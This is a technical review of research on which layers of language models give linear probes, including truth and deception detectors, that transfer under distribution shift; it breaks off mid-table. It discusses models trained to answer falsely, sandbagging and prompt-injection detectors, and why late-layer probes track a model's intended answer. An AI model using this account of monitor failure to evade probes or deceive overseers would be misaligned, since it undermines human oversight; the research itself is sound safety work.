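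The cause of the failures is uncertain because the harder statements are also longer, and because Poulis and colleagues did not measure how often the model gets these tasks right. If Llama-3.1-8B can't work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) by the time it reaches the full stop, no layer will encode whether a statement about the result is true for a probe to detect. A larger model, or one that writes out its steps first, might behave differently.

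### Asking the model to judge the statement

Which layers work well also depends on what the prompt asks the model to do. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For single facts, negations and conjunctions, the directions learned under the two prompts were nearly at right angles. For counting and sums, the directions were also dissimilar in the early and middle layers but became more similar in the last ones.

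A probe trained on bare statements could lose a great deal when the question was added, and how much depended on the layer:

- On single facts and negations, performance fell sharply at particular layers and held up at others.
- On the counting tasks there was a large gap throughout.
- On sums the probes mostly held up. The largest drop was for one operation at layer 12, where the probe was still weak on its own data.

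Training and testing under the same instruction improved transfer to the three simple factual tasks. At layer 25, average transfer to these tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.00 for probes trained on one-operation sums, and from weak to 0.96 for probes trained on two-operation sums. Transfer to the harder counting tasks did not improve. Some truth directions also became readable only at later layers or peaked lower, and under "Is the following correct?" a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on its own task.

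To find out which words were responsible, Poulis and colleagues tried prompts of the same length that began with nonsense ("Green table running bright.") or with a request to read the sentence. These also changed the direction, though less, and did not improve transfer. When they kept the question but left out "Answer", the direction was nearly the same as for bare statements. So the full change in direction requires both a question and a cue to answer it.

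At the word "Answer" the model is about to give its verdict, so a probe there could be detecting that verdict instead of the truth, as some later-layer probes did in the quirky models. The nine tasks can't rule this out, because none of them puts the model in a context where it answers falsely. The good results at layer 25 are therefore weaker evidence for late layers than they seem.

### Toxicity, sentiment and the shape of a tree

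Probe scores for different kinds of content also rise at different depths. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most steeply. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this was layer 14 for truthfulness and layer 22 for toxicity. The steepest rise for sentiment also came late.

The layer where the score rises steeply may not be the best one to probe, though, because scores are in the units of the activation vector. That vector tends to get longer with depth, which can raise the score without separating the classes any better. Palit and colleagues found that insults and expletives detected in the first layer already predicted much of a toxicity probe's score. Such a probe may therefore work at nearly any depth, at least when the toxic text contains toxic words. The study did not test whether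 it would transfer to politely worded threats.

Probes for structure come closer to testing transfer. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave language models a small tree of numbered nodes, where each node has two children, and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. They then probed the activations at the node numbers in the model's final answer for a node's depth (how many steps it is below the root) and the distance between two nodes.

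For distance, the probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps activations $x_i$ and $x_j$ into a space of at most five dimensions, such that

$$\lVert Bx_i - Bx_j \rVert \approx \text{number of steps between nodes } i \text{ and } j$$

In a tree with two levels below the root, two bottom nodes on opposite sides of the root are four steps apart, so their mapped activations should be about 4 apart. The probe for depth is an ordinary linear regression.

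In a 14B reasoning model with 48 layers, both probes worked best at about layers 25 to 35, or 52% to 73% of the way up. That range overlaps the middle third but extends well past it, and it is deeper than the layers where simple facts become readable in Llama-3.1-8B. However, Poulis and colleagues probed the full stop after a statement the model did not write, while Dawes and colleagues probed an answer the model produced after reasoning at length.

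Dawes and colleagues trained the probes on trees with one or two levels and tested them on trees with three or four. In the middle-to-late layers, predicted distances still correlated strongly with the true ones. The prediction errors grew, as expected when the longest possible path doubles from four steps to eight. Correlation, like AUROC, isn't affected by mistakes in scale, so it can stay high while the errors grow.

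The depth probe had a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.3 on the larger trees, at every layer. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance can be worked out from two nearby nodes, whereas depth needs a stable reference to the root. But much of the weakness was there before the shift, since the depth probe's correlation on small trees was only 0.37 at the best layer. On a different benchmark of tree questions, with probes trained on that benchmark, the order was reversed, with correlations at layer 30 of 0.91 for depth and 0.37 for distance.

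Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use separate data to choose the best layer for each model, which makes the best-layer figures somewhat optimistic. But the correlation for depth barely varied across layers on the larger trees, so a better choice of layer could not have raised it much.

### What "middle" can mean across tasks

The best layer sometimes varies only a little between datasets. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) reports that it is at about the 15th, 13th and 15th layers from the end for three question-answering datasets. The paper concludes that no layer suits all three, but using the 14th from the end for all of them would probably reduce performance only slightly. For tasks as similar as these, "probe the middle layers" is usable advice.

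The earliest layer where a probe scores well can be too early for it to transfer to a dissimilar task. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain facts scores very well at layer 4, but it doesn't transfer to negated statements until after layer 10. At layer 4, it ranks negated statements in exactly the wrong order, with false ones above true ones.

A layer in the middle third is not always a good choice. At layer 12, which is in that third, truth and polarity are evenly balanced and one-operation sums are still hard to read. Layer 16 is safer for facts. Probes for sums have to be placed later still, among the layers where some probes in the quirky models had begun to follow the model's answer. If a builder knows that the target data will include calculations, a few labelled sums of the simplest kind are enough to find the earliest layer where a probe can read them.

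## Does the best layer change with model size and family?

The best layer differs between models, and seems to depend more on the model family and the task than on the number of parameters. Whether probes transfer better in larger models is a separate question from whether the depth of the best layer changes with model size. For example, transfer could improve at every layer while the best layer stays halfway through the model.

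### Do probes transfer better in larger models?

Early studies found that probes transfer better in more capable models. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions in the quirky models and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The share of the performance gap that the probes recovered rose with the capability of the base model, across models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

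Larger models have more knowledge, but that alone can't explain the rise, because the measure compares each probe with what the same model can do in Alice's context, so even a weak model could score 1. The result averages over datasets and probing methods, and Mallen and colleagues read every probe at the earliest informative layer. Truth directions may be steadier in more capable models, or this way of choosing a layer may work better for them. The published curves of transfer against depth don't settle which explanation is right, because they average over all the models and would hide any shift in the best layer between models.

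*The Geometry of Truth* compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on one kind of statement generally did better on other kinds in the two larger models. For example, probes trained on number comparisons ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, whichever probing method Marks and Tegmark used.

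Differences in the activations may explain this. In the 7B model, number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appears. In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separate, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70B model, both kinds separate along a common direction. Plain and negated statements show a similar change between the early and late layers of the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that features become more abstract both in larger models and in later layers.

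Marks and Tegmark's comparison can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of layer depth, because they probed each model at a single layer. They chose that layer by swapping activations between a true and a false prompt and finding where the swap changed the model's verdict. The 7B model might have done better at another layer. There was also an exception in the largest model, 70B, where difference-in-means probes trained on city statements and their negations did poorly for reasons they could not explain.

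The relation between size and probe quality is now much better established for data like the training data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with up to a million labels each. Their truth dataset pairs statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". They define the error as 1 − AUROC and find that, with enough labels, it falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$, in billions:

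$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 72B, a probe that reads all layers gives $A$ = 0.15 and $\alpha$ = 0.22. The formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.90 at 7 billion parameters and 0.94 at 70 billion. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14%, compared with 24% in the Qwen3.5 family and 7% in Ministral-3, so the gain from a larger model depends on its family. Probes on larger models also need fewer labels. A probe on the 0.5B model needs 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while one on the 72B model needs 240.

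These scores are on held-out examples of the same kind, so they show that truth is easier to read in larger models but don't show that probes transfer better. Transfer can even be worse in a larger model, since the truth directions that changed sign during long conversations did so more dramatically in larger models.

### Absolute and relative depth

Suppose a probe transfers best at layer 16 of a 32-layer model. In an 80-layer model, the best layer would still be 16 if absolute depth matters (the number of layers the text has passed through), but 40 if relative depth matters (the fraction of the model's layers it has passed through). A rule such as "take the middle layer" assumes that relative depth matters.

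The best layer may keep the same layer number in larger models, because a simple computation may take a fixed number of steps, and adding layers after it would not delay it. It could also move deeper, because a model with more layers may spread the same work over all of them.

The clearest evidence for absolute depth comes from a task unrelated to truth. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, trained probes to recognise whether a passage contains the information needed to answer a question. Their system then drops the useless passages before the model answers. They probed Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, and Llama-3-70B, with 80, and found the same useful range in both:

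| Model | Layers | Useful range | As a share of depth | Middle third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 to 15 | 31% to 47% | about 11 to 21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 10 to 15 | 13% to 19% | about 27 to 53 |

The middle layer of the 70B model is layer 40, far above this range. Whether probing there would reduce accuracy is less clear. Jin and colleagues write in one place that performance "saturates" between layers 10 and 15, and in another that these layers are optimal. If performance only levels off, layer 40 would work about as well but waste computing time, which matters in a system meant to discard text early. If performance falls after layer 15, using layer 40 would also reduce accuracy.

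Jin and colleagues tested transfer between datasets only in the 8B model. Probes trained on one question-answering dataset and tested on another kept roughly 90% of the useful passages, with some instability, compared with nearly all when tested on the same dataset. Their 70B result therefore shows the layer where the information becomes readable, not where a probe transfers best. These layers can be far apart, as they are for probes that must transfer from plain to negated facts.

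### Six models on the same benchmark

The most direct comparison of transfer by layer across families is the sweep that Stacey and colleagues ran on the smaller version of ProbeDrift. It covers six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and reads every fourth layer on either side of the middle. These are the prediction-rejection ratios after training on several datasets from another task:

| Model | Middle −12 | −8 | −4 | Middle | +4 | +8 | +12 | Last |
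| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | about 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
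| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The average score over the six models is 0.20 both at the middle layer and four layers above it. It falls to 0.08 twelve layers below the middle and to 0.05 at the last layer. Stacey and colleagues conclude that layers in and near the middle are more robust in every model except Qwen-2.5-3B.

In Qwen, the best layer is layer 26 of 36, eight above the middle. It is 72% of the way up, beyond the middle third. The middle layer scores only 0.03. The gap is larger in the leave-one-out setting, where training mixes many other datasets and the best layer scores 0.34 while the middle layer scores 0.09. Across five runs on Llama's middle layer, the standard deviation was 0.05 after training on other tasks and 0.03 in the leave-one-out setting, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain Qwen's result.

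The best layers for Gemma and Falcon are also above the middle, by four and eight layers, but they lead by only 0.07 and 0.06, little more than one standard deviation. Falcon's curve is nearly flat. The best layer in the table ranges from 50% to 75% of depth, and part of that range is probably noise.

The table has more evidence about family than about size. Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each (Llama, OLMo and Falcon) score 0.30, 0.37 and 0.20 at the same layer. Qwen is the smallest model in the table and the only one from its family, so its late peak could be due to its size or its family.

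Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, did not move the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but it did reduce transfer from other tasks. The middle layer's transfer score dropped from 0.30 to 0.11 while its in-distribution score rose from 0.59 to 0.64, so comparing the two versions only in-distribution would miss the drop. The tuned model's leave-one-out scores were nearly level from four layers below the middle to four above, at 0.31, 0.29 and 0.31.

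Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments on cities and sums with three more instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), Gemma-2-2B (26) and Gemma-2-9B (42). In all three, probes transferred well among single facts, negations and conjunctions, but poorly to the harder counting tasks with every prompt. So the poor transfer that remained when probing the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B also occurs in other models.

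Asking "Is the following correct?" mainly helped probes trained on sums to judge simple facts in the Llama models, while in the Gemma models it mainly helped probes trained on counting. Poulis and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether the layer where truth overtakes polarity shifts between these models. They note that their results may not hold for larger models, other families or reasoning models.

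### When the best layer is a near-tie

Sweeps on a single dataset suggest much larger differences between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared layers for detecting hallucinations in seven models and found the best one at 9% of depth in GPT-2 Small, 59% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that the best layer varies systematically with model scale and architecture.

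The Pythia models don't fit that description. Their best layers, from the smallest model to the largest, are at 45%, 0%, 47% and 25% of depth. The paper calls the 25% anomalous and warns that the 0%, which is the input to the first layer, may come from an error in extracting the activations. It attributes the late peak in Qwen to instruction tuning, but the Llama comparison in ProbeDrift doesn't support that explanation.

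A best layer is only meaningful if it clearly outperforms the others, and on in-distribution data it often doesn't. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes on PopQA, a set of factual questions, in a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model. From three-eighths of the depth upwards, AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum in LLaMA and Qwen and within 0.03 in Gemma. A layer sweep could therefore pick almost any layer in the upper five-eighths of these models as the best.

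*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives a small example of how ties between layers can mislead. In a four-layer Mamba model, which doesn't use attention, layer 2 scored highest under two random seeds and layer 3 under two others. The best layer moved by a quarter of the model's depth even though the architecture and task stayed the same, so a comparison between two different models could easily show a shift of this size by chance.

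The late peak in Qwen2.5-7B may still reflect a real difference between layers rather than a tie, because probes on Qwen-2.5-3B also did best at late layers in ProbeDrift. Two models from one family are weak evidence, though, and the Qwen model tested on PopQA had no clear peak.

### The largest models

The largest models with published measurements of probe transfer by depth appear to be two with at least 70 billion parameters, one of them Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured at four depths how well probes for one ethical framework transferred to others. Transfer peaked at layer 52 in both large models, 65% of the way up. Three 7B models, including a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a turning point at about the same fraction of their depth.

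Unlike the passage-probe results, these results support describing the best layer by its relative depth. Model size changed the width of the usable range more than its position. Transfer declined little between 25% and 65% of depth in the large models but changed quickly in the small ones. With only four depths tested, though, the true peak could be several layers to either side of layer 52.

Llama-2-70B-chat is nearly the same size and also has 80 layers, but many of the probes on its attention heads reversed after about layer 23 when moved between honest and lying prompts. That is less than half as deep as the best layer for ethical frameworks. Since the models are so similar in size and depth, the gap must come from something else, most likely the kind of shift.

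*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing models on one task. Its probes detect whether an AI agent has read text containing hidden instructions, such as a command planted in a web page. The paper trained probes at every layer of seven models and tested them under several shifts at once. The curves of score against layer differed so much in shape between models that it recommends choosing a layer for each model instead of one relative depth for all. Its main results use the oracle layer, the one that scored best on the shifted test set, so they are an upper limit on what a builder could get by choosing a layer without target labels.

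Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward networks in a layer, are largely missing from this evidence. The design is common among the largest open models, but Stacey and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues, and Wu and Wei tested only dense models, in which every token uses the whole layer. The nearest available guide to the larger models is dense models with 70 billion parameters, and even in those the best depth varies from task to task.

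## Why would early and late layers transfer worse?

Late layers can transfer worse even when they still contain the information. Mallen and colleagues showed this in the quirky models by training a logistic regression on the true labels for Bob's prompts, which no real user would have. On final-layer activations it reached an AUROC of about 0.862, against 0.867 for the same kind of probe in Alice's contexts. The last layer therefore separates true from false almost as well when the model answers falsely as when it answers correctly.

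The main problem in early layers is that they contain less information for a probe to read. The layer also affects which direction the probe learns from the source labels. On Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's upcoming answer have the same labels, so the probe's direction depends on how strongly its layer represents each.

Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions, gave each the sign that worked better on Alice's easy questions, and tested them on Bob's hard ones. Directions that tracked the truth and directions that tracked Bob's answers were both "somewhat common", so either kind is easy to find by chance.

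### A constructed example with two features

This example uses invented numbers. Let $t$ be the truth about a statement and $s$ the answer the model intends to give, each either +1 or −1. In the source data, $t$ and $s$ always agree. Suppose the activation at some layer has only two numbers:

$$x = (a\,t + \varepsilon_1,\; b\,s + \varepsilon_2)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the layer represents the truth and the intended answer, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent noise terms with a standard deviation of 1.

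On the source data, the true statements average $(a, b)$ and the false ones $(-a, -b)$, so a difference-in-means probe points along $(a, b)$. Scaling that direction to length 1 changes no classification and keeps the noise in the score at a standard deviation of 1. The score is then

$$w \cdot x = \frac{a^2 t + b^2 s}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} + \varepsilon$$

On source data, $s = t$ and the average score is $t\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. If the target data are questions on which the model always intends the wrong answer, $s = -t$ and the average becomes

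$$t\,\frac{a^2-b^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

The probe classifies a statement as true when its score is positive, so its accuracy is the chance that the noise doesn't push the score across zero. For a layer with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the target score of a true statement averages 3.75 / 2.06 = 1.82, and with normally distributed noise the score stays positive 97% of the time.

| Layer | $a$ | $b$ | Source, $s = t$ | Target, $s = -t$ | Target, $s$ unrelated to $t$ |
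| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 0.3 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Late | 2 | 3 | nearly 100% | 8% | 54% |

The middle and late layers represent the truth equally strongly, and a probe that read only the first number would be right 98% of the time at either layer. The late probe fails on new data because the intended answer is the stronger feature in the late layer and using it helps predict the source labels. The late probe also has the highest source accuracy of the three, so someone choosing by source accuracy would pick it.

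A different fitting method wouldn't help in this example. Logistic regression would also give $(a, b)$, because the noise is the same in every direction.

Target accuracy starts to fall well before the reversal. With $a$ fixed at 2, raising $b$ from 0.5 to 1.5 increases source accuracy from 98% to 99% but reduces target accuracy from 97% to 76%. Target accuracy is at chance when $b = 2$ and below chance for larger $b$. The formula has the same form as the one for truth and polarity, where the competing feature is strongest in the early layers.

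The last column shows a milder shift, in which the competing feature carries no information about the truth on the target data. The late probe then drops to near chance instead of reversing. This looks more like the results in ProbeDrift, where late-layer scores after training on other tasks were mostly close to zero. A change from summarisation to trivia would not reverse a feature, but it could easily make one useless.

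The example assumes that $a$ and $b$ change with depth in a particular way, so it can't show that they do so in real models.

### One set of labels, two features in a real model

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test close to the constructed example, on a model with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. Each sequence followed one of two rules. Under ABA, the first token comes back after the second, and under ABB, the second token repeats. The final query always contained the same two tokens, but the rule varied, and so did which of the two was A.

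Consider a probe trained only on ABA sequences. "This token plays the role of A" and "this token is the correct answer" have identical labels there. Under ABB the labels are opposite, because the correct answer is now B. Testing the probe on the other rule therefore shows which of the two it learned:

| Layer | Agreement with the token's role | Agreement with the correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
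| 0 to 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% |
| 6 | 27% | 73% |
| 7 onwards | 0% | 100% |

The training labels were the same at every layer, so only depth can explain the change. The switch takes just two layers. In the quirky models, the competing features are the truth and the model's answer. The switch seems less clear-cut there, because some late-layer probes kept tracking the truth.

### Early layers and surface features

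Early layers mostly hold the wording of the text. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at each layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify the input token from its activation. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered in later layers.

A probe in an early layer can fail because the model hasn't computed the answer yet, as in the first row of the constructed example. It can also get an excellent score on the source data but fail on new data, because it relies on a surface feature that happens to match the source labels, as polarity does for plain facts.

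A related test by Rizwan and colleagues counts against the idea that probes on middle layers transfer well because token identity is hardest to read there, leaving the probe fewer surface features to rely on. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else, and checked whether the models represented the sentence and its paraphrase as closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures were most common at about the depth where token identity was hardest to read. The models did better only in later layers, where they still made many mistakes on the harder of the two test sets.

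Wording affects the activations at every depth, so a probe on a middle layer can still rely on shortcuts. For example, the proficiency probes of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan did best in the middle layers on familiar collections of essays but lost that advantage on new ones.

### Late layers and the coming answer

The last layers have to predict the next token, so it would make sense for the intended answer to dominate there. This account fits both the quirky probes that followed the model's output at later layers and the experiment with the ABA and ABB rules.

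Rizwan and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on a paraphrase test. The two versions scored almost alike up to about mid-depth and differed more above it. Instruction tuning changes how a model responds, and on this test the change appears mostly in the upper half of the layers. This is only a hint, because the test measures similarity between sentences, not the models' answers.

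Before running their experiments, Mallen and colleagues proposed a stronger version of this idea, which they called the "Chameleon" hypothesis. It holds that only the truth (or what a typical speaker would say) is represented in every context, and that the model then changes it to suit the speaker. If that change happened in the late layers, middle-layer probes would read the representation before it was altered.

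Their results don't quite fit this explanation. Probes trained to predict Bob's labels on Bob's prompts did not switch to the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. Bob's faulty answers therefore seem to be readable from the activations even there. The middle layers of these models may represent both candidate answers, and the model may strongly favour one only in later layers. That would still be a reason to probe the middle layers, but they would not represent truth in any special way.

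Late layers don't harm truth probes when no other feature competes with truth. Poulis and colleagues found that, for simple facts, probes trained at early layers had different directions from one another, while probes trained at late layers had similar ones. We would expect the opposite if late layers were bad for truth probes in general. The statements were plain claims with no lying speaker, so there was little to make truth and the competing feature differ.

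### Reversing a direction inside the model

Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the directions that the probes find. They changed the activation at one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h' = h - 2\,\langle h - \mu,\, w\rangle\, w$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation in the probe's training set and $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. An activation that lies 1.5 above the average along $w$ ends up 1.5 below it, and nothing else about it changes. If the model relies on that direction to answer, its answers should flip.

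Statisticians have argued that a predictor based on the causes of an outcome holds up better under a distribution shift than one based on variables that only correlate with it. If this explains why middle-layer probes transfer, reversing the probe's direction in the middle layers should have a large effect.

Reversing directions found by difference-in-means changed the models' answers much more than reversing those found by logistic regression or linear discriminant analysis (another standard classifier), which may help explain why difference-in-means probes transfer well. But the effect was relatively small in the middle layers, where these probes were most robust. Changes to the early layers reduced the answers to chance regardless of which method had found the direction.

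This is inconclusive, because a small effect has several possible causes. Mallen and colleagues scored the answers by their AUROC against Bob's labels, so a clean reversal would push the score towards 0, while a model broken by the change would score 0.5. They suggest the result was weak partly because the side effects of changing a middle layer can build up over the many layers that follow.

The test also has a logical problem, because a direction that tracks the truth regardless of the model's output need not influence that output. For example, Bob's answers about which hemisphere a city lies in depend on whether its longitude is above zero, so flipping the model's representation of the true hemisphere might not change them. A weak effect in the middle layers is therefore compatible with a very good truth probe.

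### Do the middle layers balance information against noise?

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Layer by Layer* that doesn't involve false answers. They used the output of every layer as a text embedding on 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark that includes classification, clustering and reranking. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

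They argue that intermediate layers strike a balance: they have already discarded low-level noise but still hold information that later layers drop. To measure how far a layer has compressed its input, they take the activations $Z$ of all the tokens in a prompt, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix $ZZ^\top$, and turn them into an entropy:

$$S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

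Each $p_i$ is the share of the activations' total size that lies along one direction. If the activations spread evenly over four directions, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If 97% lies along one direction and 1% along each of three others, the entropy is 0.17, which means the layer has compressed the prompt heavily.

In the Pythia models this entropy dips in the middle layers and rises again, and the dip is deeper in larger models. BERT, which reads text in both directions at once, shows hardly any dip. Skean and colleagues found a similar contrast among image models. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, rose until the final layer in four of them. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch as a language model predicts text. The researchers concluded that this kind of training, called autoregressive, produces the effect.

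Three other results make the explanation less convincing. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its final layer, but its entropy doesn't dip, so the dip can't be necessary for the advantage. Rizwan and colleagues ran newer models on MTEB and found that classification was worse at 40% to 60% of depth, about where the entropy was lowest. The best scores usually came in the last few layers, though not always the very last. One of their models, which reads text in both directions, also does worse in its middle layers even though its entropy stays roughly level.

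The gain from probing an intermediate layer instead of the final one can be small. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 multilingual classification tasks. Reading the residual stream at 60% of depth instead of the final layer changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 percentage points, with a mean of about half a point. Other components within the layer gave larger gains. The difference from the 2–16% reported by Skean and colleagues may come partly from the tasks and partly from the models, since much of their detailed analysis uses models of around 400 million parameters.

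None of the three studies measures transfer, either. The classification results come from a new classifier trained on each task's own labels, so in the constructed example they would roughly measure the size of $a$. The gap could be half a point on such tasks and 90 points on target data where the truth and a competing feature no longer match.

### Image classifiers under distribution shift

Research on images has tested transfer by layer more directly. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, took image classifiers that others had already trained, froze them, and fitted a linear probe at each layer using only source data. They then tested the probes on shifted data. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution.)

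The largest gains from probing an earlier layer came where the source data contained a misleading pattern. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, some combinations of hair colour and gender are rare, and each probe is scored on the group it classified least accurately. A probe on the last layer before the network's output scored 56.0%, while a probe on the best earlier layer scored 82.0%. The gain is 26 points, although the paper's introduction reports it as 20.

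| Shift | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, worst group | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA, worst group | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 79.4% | 87.1% |

The gains were small for other kinds of shift, at 2 to 5 points for noisy or blurred CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.3 to 2 points for ImageNet objects in unusual styles.

Uselis and Oh trained the probes without target images, but they used labelled target images to choose the layer. The figures in the table are therefore for something close to an oracle layer, and anyone without target labels should expect worse results.

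A comparison by Uselis and Oh on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, reproduces the finding about the quirky models' final layer. Probes trained on target data scored 93.9% at the last layer and 94.0% at the layer before it, but probes trained only on source data scored 79.4% and 86.7%. The information was equally available at both layers, but the source labels led the last-layer probe to a worse direction. On CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, the last layer of one network was 16.8 points behind the best earlier layer even when the probes were trained on plenty of target data, so that network had lost information by the end.

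Uselis and Oh also measured how sensitive each layer's activations are to the shift. They divided the average squared distance between training and test images of the same group by the average squared distance among the training images, and defined sensitivity as the difference between this ratio and 1. For example, if the average squared distance is 10 among the training images and 13 between training and test images, the sensitivity is 0.3. For rare groups, sensitivity was clearly lower in the intermediate layers than in the last one.

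### Mismatch with the pretraining data

Another proposed explanation is the difference between a model's pretraining data and the data it meets later. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Layer by layer, module by module* that Skean and colleagues had tested their image models on ImageNet, which was part of the pretraining data. Odonnat and colleagues probed every layer of a vision transformer, a transformer that reads images as a sequence of patches, on 11 other datasets.

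Deeper layers performed worse the more the data differed from what the model had been trained on. Fine-tuning the model on each dataset removed this mismatch, and accuracy was then highest at the end of the network. The model was not autoregressive, so autoregressive training can't be the whole cause of the middle-layer advantage.

The study tested a single model with 86 million parameters and did not measure mismatch directly. It ordered the datasets by how well the fine-tuned model did on them, which could also reflect ordinary difficulty. The larger study that followed in November covered 15 vision models and 18 datasets. It used the average error of a final-layer probe as its measure of mismatch, and this error had a correlation of 0.87 with the gain from choosing the best location. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a dataset on which the final layer already scores 99.7%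 can improve by at most 0.3 points.

The November study also includes a proper transfer test, in which Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures corrupted at three levels of severity. As the corruption got worse, the best location moved to earlier layers and its lead over the final layer grew. But across all the vision experiments, the best location was most often in the final layer, though in a different component from the residual stream, where probes are usually placed. The case against deep layers is therefore weaker than the March study alone suggested.

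Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) add independent support in *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*. Their probe learns how much to draw from each layer, and on tasks unlike the pretraining data it drew most on the intermediate layers.

### How far the image results carry over to language models

The image results probably carry over to language models in outline, since source labels can mislead a probe in any network, but the numbers are a poor guide. The classifiers that Uselis and Oh studied had learned the source labels themselves, including any misleading pattern in them, and their last layers were trained to separate those classes, whereas a language model's last layers are trained to predict the next token, without the probe's labels. The gains were also smaller for vision transformers, which are the image networks most similar to language models. When the probes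 had plenty of target data, the advantage of earlier layers on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures was 6.3 points in a convolutional network and 1.3 points in a vision transformer.

Mismatch with the pretraining data may also matter less for a model trained on most of the public internet. In the November study, the gain from probing at the best location shrank as pretraining grew, from a 15.7% cut in error in the family with the least pretraining to 7.6% in the family with the most. Odonnat and colleagues caution that the families differ in other ways. They tested distribution shift only in the vision models, so the language results can't confirm the explanation.

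Mismatch doesn't explain why some late-layer probes went wrong on Bob's prompts in the quirky models, because fine-tuning had exposed those models to both Alice's and Bob's prompts. Competition between the truth and the answer the model is about to give does explain that failure. Mismatch might explain more of the losses in ProbeDrift, where the topic and the task change and nobody has instructed the model to answer falsely. No published experiment on language models separates the two explanations.

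### Choosing directions within one layer

If a probe transfers poorly because it learned the wrong direction, one could keep the same layer and restrict which directions the probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) did this at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

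They found the principal components of the source activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept the top 100 and searched for a small subset on which a probe trained on source data transferred well. The search added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, and stopped at 8 to 15 components on average.

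| Target data | Source probe, all directions | Source probe, best subset | Source probe, subset chosen without target data | Probe trained on target data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
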